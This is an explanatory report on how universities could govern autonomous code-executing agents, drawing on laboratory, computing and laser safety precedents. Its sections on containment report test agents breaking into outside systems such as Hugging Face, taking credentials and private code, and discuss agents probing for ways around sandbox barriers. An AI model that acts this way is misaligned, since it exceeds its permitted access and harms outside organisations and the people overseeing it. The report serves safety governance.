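# University laboratory safety rules for running autonomous code-executing agents

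## What code-executing agents do, and which university offices already regulate risky work

A code-executing agent is a program in which an AI model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, then uses the result to choose the next one. University researchers use agents to write software, analyse data and run experiments, and some study the agents themselves. American universities already have offices that regulate lasers, chemicals, shared computers and network use. Those offices might also be able to set baseline rules for agents, meaning minimum operating conditions for every experiment on campus that involves one. That depends on what an agent does when it runs and on what each office already has the authority to require or stop.

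### The agent's cycle

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founding employees, described a compact example called "autoresearch" in March 2026. According to VentureBeat, the agent starts with a script that trains a small language model and a fixed computing budget, typically five minutes on a graphics processor. It reads the script and forms a hypothesis, for instance that a different learning rate would help. It then edits the code, runs the training and checks the validation loss, an error score on text that the model did not train on. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit. If not, it restores the old version and tries something else. One overnight run completed 126 experiments. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports a longer run of 700 experiments over two days, which found 20 changes that shortened training. The same changes made a somewhat larger model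 train 11% faster.

If a graduate student writes an ordinary script to try 126 learning rates overnight, anyone who reads it beforehand can list what it will do. The agent's actions aren't fixed in advance. The model chooses its fortieth edit based on how it interprets the first 39 results, and that edit can be any code it is able to write. Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for better model designs. AutoML systems mostly pick their next change by random variation or evolutionary algorithms. Karpathy answered that his system had a language model "writing arbitrary code, learning from previous experiments, with access to the internet". He meant this as a claim about research power, but a safety officer would want to ask about much the same features.

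Agents differ from ordinary scripts in degree, since scripts also have bugs and surprise their authors. But a reviewer can read a script, whereas for an agent experiment they can read only the agent's instructions and the limits around it. In autoresearch, the agent may modify one file and optimises one score, and each experiment has a time limit. A plain text file sets out what the agent should do, what it must not change, and when it should stop and report, but these instructions limit the agent only as long as the model follows them.

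An autonomous workflow is a run in which an agent repeats its cycle without a person approving each action. The University of Kansas' *AI Agents*, an advisory last updated in June 2026, warns that agents can act so quickly that a mistake, such as deleting files, is often complete before the user can intervene. It advises users to watch agents closely while they run and to stop them at once if they visit unexpected sites or start making unintended changes. This is sensible for someone filling in forms with a browser assistant, but it does not fit an experiment designed to run overnight without supervision.

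### Why containment became a practical concern

The usual technical precaution is a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to limit what a program can reach. It might give the program access to one folder of files and no internet connection. Containment is a broader term for all the technical and human measures that keep an experiment's effects within its intended limits, including having someone who reads the logs and can end the run.

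In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that agents had reached outside systems during company tests, none of which were run by a university. In the largest case, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained access to credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's report also listed a customer of the company Modal Labs and a user of another, unnamed service among those affected. OpenAI's on-call staff had received a monitoring alert on 27 June and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the breach only about a week after it happened; by then Hugging Face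 had found the intrusion itself. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, counted some 700 participating agents, though OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test sessions and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. It missed a fourth incident, from January, which came to light in August, according to The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing*. Meta's case involved a misconfigured test and one outside service, according to IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*.

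How much of this applies to universities is debatable. Few university groups are likely to run hundreds of agents at once with the models' usual safeguards loosened, but the kind of test was ordinary. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that people in the field had run such tests for years. The difference, he said, was the models' capability. The organisational failures could also happen outside a frontier laboratory. ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests* reported that in Anthropic's first three cases, a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner left internet access open although the prompt described it as closed. None of the targets had noticed. A professor and a student could just as easily misunderstand each other about a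 network setting. Nobody at either company seems to have been responsible for checking from outside the project.

### Three offices that can already switch things off

Universities do have people with that job for other hazards. Virginia Tech is the main example here because it publishes the rules of all three relevant systems. Other universities appear where their arrangements differ.

The environmental health and safety office (EHS office) exists to prevent injury, illness and environmental damage from physical, chemical, biological and radiation hazards. Its authority comes from workplace and environmental laws, including the federal Laboratory Standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and from a university policy that turns legal duties into campus rules. Virginia Tech's *Environmental Health and Safety Policy* (2001, rewritten in October 2025) lets the executive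 director of EHS immediately suspend any activity that presents an immediate danger to people, property or the environment, or that involves significant or repeated noncompliance. Work resumes only when the director approves.

Safety officers call this kind of power stop-work authority, meaning the power to halt an activity at once, before any finding of fault. Universities differ in who holds it and who decides when work can resume. Under the University of Michigan's *Safety Management Policy*, faculty and staff who see an immediate danger have both the right and the duty to stop the activity. It can't resume until the supervisor and the environmental health and safety office, which is outside the laboratory, have verified that controls are in place. Harvey Mudd College's *Stop-Work Policy* extends the responsibility to students and to visitors who use its facilities. Restarting work in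 a faculty laboratory there requires approval from the principal investigator (PI), usually a professor, who is responsible for the project and the people working on it and has the most to gain from resuming it. The PI must first consult the department chair or another listed person.

EHS rules also place duties on PIs before anything goes wrong. At Virginia Tech, a PI must keep written hazard assessments, document training and audit the laboratory every year. People must report near misses, unplanned events that caused no harm but could have. OpenAI had something close to a near miss about a month before the June alert, when an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. Work with animals, human participants or ionising radiation needs prior approval from a named committee. Virginia Tech's list of such committees includes none for software.

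An EHS director could clearly halt an agent that was driving a robot arm towards a person. It is much less clear whether the director could halt one that was deleting a neighbouring group's data. Michigan's formal Stop Work Order covers situations that may cause death, serious injury or significant harm to the environment, which does not include lost files. Virginia Tech's wording includes danger to "property" but does not define the word. A director could try to apply it to data, but this would be a surprising use of the power, since the training duties in the same policy refer to chemicals, biohazards, radiation and physical or mechanical hazards.

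Research computing is the unit that runs a university's clusters, the banks of linked computers that many research groups share. The hazard is that one user's jobs can waste computing resources and slow or block everyone else's. The unit has power over users because it controls the machines and because users consent to its rules. To get an account, a person accepts an acceptable use policy, a set of rules for using the university's computers or network. Virginia Tech's research computing unit, ARC, counts using the cluster as agreement to its *Acceptable Use Policy*. Staff may kill an offending job without warning and tell the PI about major infractions, and users who repeatedly break the rules can lose their accounts. American researchers can also use supercomputers through the national programme ACCESS. Under its acceptable use policy, the PI is responsible for vetting users, and either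 the PI or the provider of the machine can suspend them.

Suppose a student ran something like autoresearch on Virginia Tech's cluster. The cluster's policy forbids heavy computation on the login nodes, the shared machines where users sign in, so the student would have to send the training runs to the compute nodes. The policy also discourages submitting many very short jobs, and 126 five-minute jobs might well draw a complaint. Both rules concern load, so an agent that copied another group's files to an outside server while using only one processor would not break the cluster's limits on computing time, memory or queueing. ARC's policy does not mention agents, though some other clusters now have rules for them.

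Copying those files would be a matter for information security, the third system, which protects the university's systems and data against intrusion, loss and disclosure. A chief information security officer (CISO) typically runs it. According to Virginia Tech's *University Information Technology Security Program* (2006), the state of Virginia delegated to the university full responsibility for its own information technology security, through an agreement under a 2005 law, and the university's governing board approved the resulting programme. Virginia Tech's *Policy for Securing Technology Resources and Services* (2016) gives the vice president for information technology the authority to ensure compliance. The rules cover any device that joins the campus network or stores university data, including a student's own laptop.

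The information security office can disconnect devices and suspend users' access. Virginia Tech may disconnect any device from its network until it has resolved a suspected security incident, after attempting to notify the person responsible. Virginia Tech's *Acceptable Use and Administration of Computer and Communication Systems* (1991, current version 2020) also lets the university temporarily deny a person access during an investigation if that appears necessary to protect its systems or limit liability. Clemson University's *Authority and Responsibility* describes a similar power over any device or account that staff believe is compromising security, though they must consult the department before disconnecting a device except in critical situations. These powers amount to stop-work authority, although information security officers do not usually use that term. A laboratory safety officer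 can spot an unguarded machine and stop work before anyone gets hurt, whereas information security staff mostly act once a device looks badly maintained or network traffic looks abnormal.

The account holder is responsible for what the agent does. Virginia Tech's acceptable use standard, updated in July 2025, makes users responsible for all activities on their user name or originating from their system. It has no exception for actions that a model chose and the user never saw. Its examples of wasted resources include intentionally placing a program in an endless loop. Read literally, that could cover an agent with no stopping rule, though the clause was presumably written for much simpler cases.

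Some universities have begun to address agents by name, mainly as products that someone buys. The University of Minnesota's *Artificial Intelligence* guidance requires information security staff to review a use case whenever a vendor has access to university data, and to review it again when the product changes, including when a new model version arrives. The repeat review suits agents well, since a new model can behave differently inside an unchanged program. But a doctoral student who connects a downloadable model to a command line on a laboratory workstation would not trigger a review, because no vendor is involved. University of Kansas guidance says agents "may be appropriate in controlled research environments" and that researchers should apply appropriate safeguards and oversight. It refers them to a federal risk-management framework and requires ethics review where human subjects or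 identifiable data are involved. For other experiments, it lets researchers decide what counts as controlled and which safeguards are appropriate.

A PI planning an overnight agent run may therefore answer to three offices and still find no rule about whether to test the sandbox first, who should be awake, or who decides whether to restart the run. What could such rules be, and who in a university could impose them?

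## The Texas Tech explosion: a safety office that could inspect but not stop work

On 7 January 2010, a chemistry graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers when a compound he was stirring detonated. The explosion also burned his hands and face and injured one of his eyes. At the time, the university had a written chemical safety plan and an EHS office that inspected its laboratories. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which has no power to regulate or punish, published a case study in 2011. Its investigators paid as much attention to how the university organised safety as to the chemistry, so their findings are relevant to other kinds of risky research.

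### How 100 milligrams became ten grams

The student was in his fifth year and worked on an explosives-detection programme that the Department of Homeland Security funded through Northeastern University. The funding agreements required committees to approve research on human subjects, laboratory animals and recombinant DNA before it began, but required no such approval for making explosives. The student had never worked with explosives before joining the project. He had no formal training and prepared by reading the literature.

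According to CSB's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, the two PIs had set a 100-milligram limit on how much of a compound anyone could make. They told some students about it in conversation and assumed that senior students would tell newcomers. None of the students the investigators interviewed knew of a strict 100-milligram limit. They thought they should work with "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams.

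About a month before the accident, the student and a first-year student he was mentoring began making a nickel hydrazine perchlorate derivative in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. Testing its explosive properties used up material, so they would have needed several batches, which they worried would differ. They decided instead to make a single batch of about ten grams, a hundred times the PIs' limit. They did not consult either PI, and no written rule of the laboratory, the department or the university required them to.

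Small amounts of the compound had not ignited or exploded on impact when wet with water or hexane, so the students assumed that a larger amount would behave the same way. The older student put about half of the product in a mortar, added hexane and gently broke up the clumps with a pestle. He then took off his goggles and walked away. The compound detonated when he came back, still without goggles, to stir it once more. Nobody knows exactly how much the students had made, because they never weighed it.

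The research groups had been given a clear warning about three years earlier, when a student mixed up units of measurement and made 30 grams of a known explosive. The PI found out only by asking about the quantity at a group meeting, and immediately divided the material into smaller, safer portions. Nobody reported this near miss outside the research groups. The student who was later injured had seen the exchange, but he evidently had not learned from it what the limit was. In another incident, in 2007, a reaction began to bang loudly and the frightened student ran away. The lesson reported to CSB was that students should stay to inform emergency responders. The investigators thought the group had missed two more important problems, both of which remained in 2010. Nobody had formally assessed the hazard beforehand, and there was no policy on when students should ask the PI for advice.

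### Inspectors without the power to close a laboratory

The chemistry department had 118 laboratories. Its own safety adviser and an inspector from the EHS office audited them, frequently found violations and reported them to the PI and the department chair. Often nobody fixed the problems. The EHS office had no authority to shut a laboratory down, and its staff saw themselves as consultants to the department. Some PIs felt that notifying the chair of violations amounted to "building a case" against them, and some said they could not "babysit" their students.

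The university's structure gave inspectors no good way to take a problem to someone with authority over a PI. Professors answered to their chair, then to the dean and the provost, the university's chief academic officer. The vice president for research also had influence over them, through control of research policy and internal research money. EHS was part of the facilities office and answered to the vice president for administration and finance. It was neither required nor expected to send inspection findings to the provost or the vice president for research. Chairs did see the findings, but they are usually PIs themselves, which CSB regarded as a potential conflict.

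Stop-work authority alone probably would not have prevented the explosion. An inspector would have had to visit on the right day or hear about the ten-gram batch. Two students decided to scale up, and even their PIs did not know. An office with real authority could more plausibly have helped earlier, by requiring a written procedure and a quantity limit before anyone made explosives, or by following up when people in the laboratory wore ordinary glasses instead of safety goggles.

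After the explosion, all the universities in the programme voluntarily halted their laboratory work with explosive materials until they had made safety changes and an independent board of experts could audit their written procedures. The halt lasted about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten months elsewhere. The programme later introduced annual audits, and compulsory stop-work orders for laboratories that failed to correct deficiencies. The expert board recommended a limit of 500 milligrams, following Navy guidelines under which that amount could injure someone but not permanently. Texas Tech's PIs considered this too risky and chose 50 milligrams. This time the university's biosafety committee recorded the limit, and the university extended the committee's remit to cover explosives.

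Texas Tech also made the EHS director report directly to the vice president for research. This connected the inspectors to someone with influence over professors, but it did not settle who could close a laboratory. Four years after the accident, Texas Tech University's internal auditors recommended in their *Report on Laboratory Safety* (2014) that the university's leaders "firmly establish" the EHS office's role and authority. The chemical hygiene officer, the EHS employee responsible for the chemical safety plan, already had the authority to remove people from laboratories for breaking the rules, but told the auditors that removing research staff was a job for departmental safety officers or PIs. Other EHS staff said that the department or college should decide whether to lock a PI out. The auditors warned that an unsafe laboratory could keep running while people worked out who should lock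 it.

The auditors also found that EHS sent inspection results to the PI but did not report even serious problems to the department's management or the new laboratory safety committee. EHS had created forms for near misses, but the safety plan did not explain how anyone would use them. The vice president for research who had handled communication with CSB had left, and the remaining staff were unsure who was responsible for carrying out CSB's recommendations.

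Texas Tech University's *Laboratory Safety Manual* now specifies who can close a laboratory and when. EHS may immediately close a work area that endangers life or health imminently. For chronic or serious violations, a safety committee recommends closure and the office of the vice president for research sends the PI a written notice. The PI can appeal, but must leave the meeting before the committee's final discussion and vote. Closure can range from a sign on the door to new locks, and a closed area reopens only after EHS has checked it. EHS still mostly advises and coordinates, and Texas Tech University's *University Health and Safety Program* (2026) gives supervisors primary responsibility for day-to-day safety.

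### What the federal standard covers, and whom

Texas Tech's safety plan contained little about explosions because the university had modelled it on a federal rule with the same gap. OSHA's *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* (29 CFR 1910.1450), known as the Laboratory Standard, dates from 1990. OSHA's earlier chemical rules suited factories, where workers handle large quantities of the same substances in repetitive processes. Laboratory workers use small amounts of many chemicals and often change their procedures, so OSHA gave employers an outline and let them write the detailed rules.

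The result is a chemical hygiene plan, a written programme for protecting employees from the hazardous chemicals in their laboratory. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the plan to include standard operating procedures, training and criteria for choosing protective measures. The employer must review it at least once a year. The plan must also state which operations require prior approval from the employer or someone the employer designates. The employer decides which operations those are, so a university can choose a short list.

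The employer must also appoint a chemical hygiene officer, an employee with the training or experience to give technical guidance on the plan. The standard does not specify the officer's position in the organisation, and its definition of the role does not include the power to close a laboratory. A university could therefore meet this requirement by appointing a well-qualified officer who has no authority to give orders.

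The standard concentrates on health hazards, which are harms from chemical exposure such as poisoning, cancer or skin damage. It classes explosiveness and flammability as physical hazards, covers them only as a topic for employee training, and does not require anyone to assess the risk of an explosion. Texas Tech's plan required written procedures for chemicals that cause cancer, genetic mutations or birth defects, but not for explosives. Its requirement for prior approval did not cover physical hazards either. The university's separate procedure for explosives covered training but none of the plan's other protections, so a laboratory making explosives could have followed the plan without assessing the risk of an explosion.

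The Laboratory Standard did not legally bind Texas Tech. Federal OSHA does not regulate state governments as employers, and Texas had no law extending workplace safety rules to public employees, including those at public universities. Texas Tech had adopted its plan voluntarily in 1997. A private university in the same city would have had to comply, as would a public university in a state that applies these rules to its own employees.

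CSB asked OSHA to tell laboratories that they needed to control physical hazards as well. OSHA responded by revising an appendix to the standard, according to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* of September 2013. The appendix now includes the board's advice that an EHS office report directly to a person or office with the authority to make improvements. But the appendix is only guidance, so even a university bound by the standard can keep the reporting line that Texas Tech's safety office had in 2010. Texas Tech added physical hazards to its plan in January 2013, and CSB closed its recommendation to do so as satisfactorily met in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* of June 2015.

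OSHA can also act against dangers that none of its detailed standards cover, using the general duty clause, section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act. According to the University of Utah's *General Duty Clause*, employers must keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are causing, or are likely to cause, "death or serious physical harm" to their employees. The National Law Review notes that this duty covers only an employer's own employees. The clause therefore does not protect members of the public or, presumably, students who are not on the payroll.

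British law protects more people. Section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires employers to run their operations, as far as is reasonably practicable, without exposing people they do not employ to health or safety risks. A British university therefore has a duty to protect its students and neighbours as well as its staff. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the act, calls the scope of section 3 "very broad" and has a special policy on when to enforce it. The risk must still be to health or safety, so section 3 might apply if a university's agent altered a hospital's medication records, which could harm patients, but almost certainly would not if the agent deleted a retailer's sales records.

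### Which lessons apply to agents

If a PI tells a student to run an agent only "in the sandbox", the student may think any virtual machine counts, even one with an open internet connection. The Texas Tech students likewise had their own idea of what "a very small amount" meant, and Anthropic and its evaluation partner had a similar misunderstanding about internet access in 2026. A written limit would specify which addresses the agent may contact, which files it may change and how long it may run. The student could then check the setup against the document instead of guessing what the PI meant.

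Writing the limit down is only a start because, as the CSB investigators explained, safety controls are less reliable when someone has to act for them to work. Goggles, for example, protect only people who wear them. An instruction telling an agent to stay off the internet has much the same weakness. A firewall that blocks outside connections doesn't depend on the agent following instructions, although someone can still misconfigure it. Research groups studying agents can use software to cap the number of agents, the running time and the money spent, whereas a chemist can't easily build a 100-milligram limit into a flask.

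The Texas Tech students judged the risk of ten grams by how a fraction of a gram had behaved. A researcher who has watched one agent work sensibly for an hour might use the same reasoning to launch 200 overnight. This could take as little as changing one number in a settings file, and the rest of the group might not notice.

But the comparison with chemistry is imperfect. The explosives experts could state their limit as a mass and had Navy guidelines on what 500 milligrams would do to a person. Nobody has an equivalent figure for agents. A single agent with an administrator's password could do more damage than 200 agents with no network connection, so a limit on the number of agents would have to be combined with limits on access. Any threshold would involve guesswork at first, which is tolerable as long as the university revises the threshold after near misses.

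Researchers would also need a way to change an approved limit. The Department of Energy's explosives manual, which CSB cited as an example, requires contractors to request exemptions from mandatory safety rules in writing. An experienced engineer reviews each request, and approved requests must include plans for dealing with any new risk. CSB found no comparable guidance for university laboratories, where researchers change experiments as part of their daily work. Agent experiments would pose the same difficulty, since requiring approval for every revised prompt would stall research and lead people to ignore the rule. A more realistic rule would require researchers to talk with the PI when an experiment gains internet access, receives new passwords or grows well beyond the number of agents already tested.

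An agent that reaches an outside website but does nothing harmful there has had the equivalent of a laboratory near miss. The natural reaction is to correct the network setting and carry on. That deals with the immediate problem, much as the PI did by dividing up the 30 grams, but other groups using the same settings learn nothing. Texas Tech University's *Laboratory Personnel Responsibilities* now tells laboratory staff to report near misses through a university system. CSB had recommended making one point of authority responsible for ensuring that someone acts on such reports. For agents, that person would need to understand network logs, a skill universities do not look for in a chemical hygiene officer.

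The lesson about reporting lines applies less directly. In 2010, Texas Tech's inspectors could not lock the laboratory themselves, so they needed help from someone with power over the professors. Research computing and information security staff can already cut off an account or a device without the PI's agreement. But they do not necessarily have the authority to make a PI train students, write down limits or test a sandbox before the first run. Measures like these would have had the best chance of preventing the Texas Tech accident, and a technical office would need the backing of someone with authority over professors to impose them. It would need the same backing if a group ran its agents on a commercial cloud service, where the university may have no way to shut them down.

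The legal mandate for laboratory safety mostly does not extend to code-executing agents. Suppose a student's agent gets into another university's server and deletes a research group's data. The Laboratory Standard does not apply because no hazardous chemical is involved. The general duty clause does not apply either, because no employee of the student's university faces death or serious physical harm. Section 3 of the British act covers people who work elsewhere, but lost data is not a risk to their health or safety. An EHS office could not use any of these laws to stop the run. Nor could it use Texas Tech's emergency power to close a work area, which also requires a danger to life or health. This changes when an agent controls equipment that could injure someone.

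### What a university could add by its own policy

Workplace law sets the minimum duties of an EHS office, and a university can add to them, as Texas Tech did with its voluntary plan. Texas Tech University's *Laboratory Safety Manual* (2025), the university policy that makes the safety manual binding, applies the federal standard to the university's laboratories and also covers biological materials, lasers and radioactive materials. The policy does not list software, but the university could add it, just as it added explosives to its biosafety committee's work.

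There is also some precedent for protecting more than people's health. An older handbook of the Texas Tech University Health Sciences Center (TTUHSC), a sister institution, gives the center's safety department authority to deal with an imminent hazard to "life and/or property". Like Virginia Tech's similar wording, this leaves unclear whether property includes data. A university that wants to cover damage to data and computer systems, including those of outsiders, would do better to say so explicitly.

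Such a policy could define autonomous workflows as a regulated research activity. It could require PIs to record the limits of each experiment, tell researchers where to report near misses and name someone who can halt a run. EHS offices have experience with much of the administration, such as training records, inspections and checking that problems have been corrected. They would need help with the technical judgements, and more of it for software than for other laboratory work. CSB pointed out that EHS staff are unlikely to fully understand the particular hazards of every laboratory, and suggested audits by the researchers involved and by others with similar backgrounds.

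A committee could supply some of that knowledge. Texas Tech University's *Institutional Laboratory Safety Committee* (2023) describes a faculty-led body that certifies investigators and their laboratories for work with hazardous chemicals. At least one faculty member must use or know about explosive materials, and at least two must use neither chemicals nor explosives. A similar committee for agents might include both people who build them and people whose data or machines they could harm. A committee would be too slow in an emergency, so one person would also need the power to act immediately, as laser safety officers can at some universities.

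Texas Tech University's *TTU’s Ongoing Response* acknowledges that an internal investigation of the accident found violations of more than 20 internal protocols and procedures. The PIs knew that the chemical hygiene plan existed but had not read all of it. According to the university's *TTU Self-Imposed Recommendations*, the president responded by requiring the provost and the vice president for research to make laboratory safety part of annual evaluations. Unlike an inspection report, an evaluation could affect a professor's career.

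Funders can also press universities to improve safety. After the accident, the Department of Homeland Security added a safety condition to its 2011 agreements with all the universities in its research centres. The universities had to identify hazards, ensure faculty oversaw student researchers and have independent experts review their safety protocols. They also had to pass these requirements on to subcontractors, which is what Texas Tech had been. An agency that funds agent research could write similar terms, and they would bind a public university in Texas even though the Laboratory Standard does not.

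Texas Tech's auditors found in 2014 that the environmental health and safety office had not inspected some laboratories for more than 18 months, although its goal was to visit each one every year, and that it had no plan for catching up. If a university made such an office responsible for agents without adding staff, the office would probably not check whether laboratories followed the new rules. Agent experiments would also be harder to find, since an inspector walking through the laboratory would see only a computer.

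## Laser safety officers: hazard classes and a named person who can halt an experiment

Universities that use powerful lasers usually appoint a laser safety officer, who checks that each laser has suitable protections and can often stop an experiment immediately. A strong beam can permanently damage an eye faster than a person can blink, and researchers rebuild their laser set-ups too often for an annual inspection to catch every hazard. Laser programmes therefore assign each device a hazard class and put a particular person in charge of its safe use. An equivalent officer for agent experiments is easier to imagine than an equivalent set of hazard classes.

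### From registration to the first beam

Suppose a physics group at the University of Oregon buys a green laser with a continuous two-watt beam. Under the university's *Laser Safety Program Manual* (August 2025), most of what the group must do depends on the laser's class. The power limits below apply to visible, continuous beams.

| Class | Power | Hazard | What Oregon requires |
|---|---|---|---|
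| 1 | Too low to cause injury | None in normal operation | Short safety briefing |
| 2 | Up to 1 milliwatt | Staring into the beam | Short safety briefing |
| 3R | Up to 5 milliwatts | Looking directly into the beam, with a low risk of injury | Short safety briefing |
| 3B | 5 to 500 milliwatts | Eye injury from the beam or a mirror-like reflection, even briefly | Registration, hazard evaluation, written procedure, training and a controlled area |
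| 4 | Over 500 milliwatts | Eye and skin injury, including from scattered light; fire | As for 3B, with more of the controls compulsory |

The new two-watt laser is in Class 4, so the PI must designate a lab laser safety officer. Before anyone switches the laser on, the officer sends the EHS office a registration form, a hazard evaluation and a written operating procedure. The registration form records the serial number, the room and the person responsible. The hazard evaluation includes a diagram of the beam's path, the barriers around it and the zone where the light exceeds the safe level. The lab must resubmit the documents if it moves the laser or modifies it in a way that might change the hazard.

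Each operator must take an online course every year, receive in-person training on the particular laser, and get the lab officer's written approval. EHS receives the paperwork, but the manual does not require EHS to approve the experiment, so the laboratory decides whether to start.

The manual also calls for physical protections. Beam blocks and barriers keep the light inside a controlled area, and many lasers have interlocks, which cut off the beam automatically when someone opens a door or a protective housing. The Laser Institute of America's *The Laser Safety Officer* describes such engineered controls as more expensive than written procedures but far more reliable. Oregon still accepts procedural controls at the entrance to a laser area. Georgia Tech requires a clearly marked emergency stop in every Class 4 area, and allows procedures in place of door interlocks only where interlocks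 are not feasible or appropriate.

The lab officer audits the lasers once a year, and EHS does its own annual inspection. The officer's checklist covers whether the interlocks work and whether the laboratory has a protocol for running lasers unattended. A checklist for overnight agent runs would need a similar item on unattended operation.

Oregon's lab officer can stop laser operations whenever they see unsafe practices. The laser manual does not give EHS the same power. One advantage is that the officer knows the equipment and is probably nearby when something goes wrong. But the PI chooses and supervises the officer. If the officer is a postdoctoral researcher who needs the PI's recommendation for their next job, stopping the PI's experiment could take some courage.

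### Officers and committees outside the laboratory

Other universities put the main officer outside the research group. Under Purdue University's *Laser Safety Guidelines* (2023), a laser safety committee appoints the officer, who must give written approval for any use of a Class 3B or Class 4 laser and can terminate operations at any time. The committee must also approve new projects and amendments, but it meets only twice a year. PIs need the officer's approval before they use the laser, and the application then goes to the committee's next meeting. Few researchers would wait six months for permission to run a program, so a university could handle agent experiments the same way.

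Georgia Tech's *Laser Safety Policy Manual* (2010), last revised in 2021, gives both the committee and the laser safety officer the power to suspend, restrict or terminate a laser project if its controls are inadequate or after any accident or injury. The executive vice president for research grants this authority, so it comes from someone with influence over professors. The officer can't also chair the committee.

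Georgia Tech also has a timetable for PIs who ignore inspection findings. If the PI has not documented a correction within a month of the due date, the committee's chair is notified. After two months, the department chair is notified too. After three months, all lasers under that PI's supervision are suspended from use until the corrections are complete. A deadline that leads to suspension makes it less likely that people will get used to a known problem, as they did at Texas Tech.

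The University of Tennessee Health Science Center (UTHSC) is less specific about penalties. Its safety staff inspect laser areas every quarter, more often than at Oregon, but the penalties section of its *Laser Safety Program*, published in October 2025, still contains the template's instruction to "describe the appropriate sanctions for non-compliance, if any". Frequent inspections may find more problems, but a PI would not learn from this document what happens if the problems remain.

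### A voluntary standard that becomes a university rule

These programmes all draw on ANSI Z136.1, the American National Standard for Safe Use of Lasers, which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approves and the Laser Institute of America publishes. It is a consensus standard, meaning that people with a substantial interest in the subject have agreed on its rules. It recommends that any facility with Class 3B or Class 4 lasers designate a laser safety officer with the authority to enforce controls.

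ANSI standards are voluntary unless an organisation requires them, according to *Laser Hazards*, a chapter of OSHA's technical manual. When a university adopts the standard, following it becomes a condition of working in its laboratories, and the university can give its officer the power to enforce it. Universities also choose which edition to adopt and can allow exceptions. Oregon and Purdue base their programmes on the 2022 edition, while Georgia Tech's manual uses the 2014 edition.

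Federal law has a smaller role. Manufacturers must classify and label the lasers they sell, so a research group usually knows a new laser's class when it arrives. OSHA has no comprehensive standard for using lasers, although Purdue claims in its guidelines that OSHA requires every organisation with lasers to have a safety programme. OSHA can cite an employer under the general duty clause, and the employer must then use standards such as Z136.1 to correct the problem. A voluntary standard can therefore have some legal force, but only where the danger is serious enough for the clause to apply.

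Radiation safety officers enforce rules backed by a government licence. Oregon Department of Human Services' *Licensing of Radioactive Material* prohibits anyone in the state from possessing or using radioactive material without authorisation under a licence. According to the University of Oregon's *Radiation Safety Manual* (2023), violations in one campus facility could lead the state to end all licensed uses of radiation at the university. The radiation safety officer can suspend a researcher who flagrantly disregards the rules, and a committee then decides whether to restore, change or revoke the authorisation. eCFR's *Requirements for the issuance of a Type A specific license* makes such a committee compulsory for the comparable federal licence and requires it to review safety evaluations before any material is used. A laser safety officer mostly has to rely on the university's support,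 although Georgia Tech's officer must register Class 3B and Class 4 lasers with the state and report laser injuries to it.

The laser model is the more useful precedent for agents because a university could adopt an outside standard or write its own without waiting for a licensing law. However, its safety officer would have only as much authority as the university's leaders were willing to defend.

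### Why a laser can have a hazard class

Classification works for lasers because people can measure a beam's output and compare it with the amount of light that injures an eye. The comparison relies on the maximum permissible exposure (MPE), the most laser light that an unprotected eye or skin can receive without harm. The MPE is based on biological research and depends on the wavelength and the length of the exposure.

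The upper limit of Class 2 shows how this works. OSHA's chapter lists ANSI's values from 1993. For red light from a helium-neon laser, the MPE is 2.5 milliwatts per square centimetre for a quarter of a second, which is about how long people take to blink or turn away from a bright light. A fully dilated pupil is 7 millimetres across and has an area of 0.385 square centimetres. Multiplying the two gives the most power that can safely enter the eye in that time:

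2.5 mW/cm² × 0.385 cm² ≈ 0.96 mW

This is almost exactly the 1-milliwatt limit for Class 2. People normally look away from a Class 2 beam before it does any damage, but deliberately staring into it may not be safe.

Safety officers use the same limit to choose protective eyewear. The required optical density is the base-10 logarithm of the worst expected exposure divided by the MPE. In one of OSHA's examples, someone looks straight into a five-watt argon laser for ten minutes. The exposure is almost 800,000 times the limit, so the eyewear needs an optical density of 5.9. Officers can also calculate where people need protection. In another OSHA example, the direct beam of a 100-watt infrared laser exceeds the ten-second exposure limit up to 792 metres away. If the beam scatters off a rough surface, the hazardous distance shrinks to 0.8 metres.

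A laser's class depends on how much light can escape during normal operation. An industrial cutter may contain a Class 4 laser and still count as Class 1, because its housing blocks the beam and interlocks shut it off if somebody opens a panel. When a technician removes the housing for repairs, the Class 4 precautions apply again. At Purdue, only the manufacturer or the laser safety officer can reclassify a system as Class 1, so a PI can't avoid the rules just by enclosing the beam.

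### The same agent in two places

Agents could be classified as the enclosed laser is, by what they can reach, however capable the model is. Suppose a doctoral student uses an agent to improve a program that analyses microscope images. The agent runs a downloaded model on a workstation with no network connection. It works on copies of the images, and its account has no administrator rights. If it goes wrong, it might delete the copies or fill the disk, and the student would lose a night's work.

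The workstation is slow, so the student moves the agent to the group's commercial cloud account. The PI's access key is in a settings file so that the agent can start extra machines. The model and instructions are the same, but the PI created the key with full rights over the account, so the agent can now delete the whole group's stored data, make private files public, or start 100 machines and leave them running at the group's expense. It can also contact computers outside the university from those machines.

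On the laser scale, the isolated workstation would be something like Class 1 and the cloud version Class 4. These classes seem about right, and an officer could assign them from a list of the agent's permissions without knowing much about the model. Oregon's requirement to resubmit paperwork when a laser moves would also cover this change if a university applied it to agents. If the PI replaced the key with one that could only read one folder and start one machine, the hazard would fall again.

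But a list of permissions does not describe the whole hazard. Unlike a laser beam, an agent may look for a way around its barriers, such as by trying another connection when one is blocked. A more capable model might escape a sandbox that had held the previous one, so the student could increase the hazard by upgrading the model without changing any permissions.

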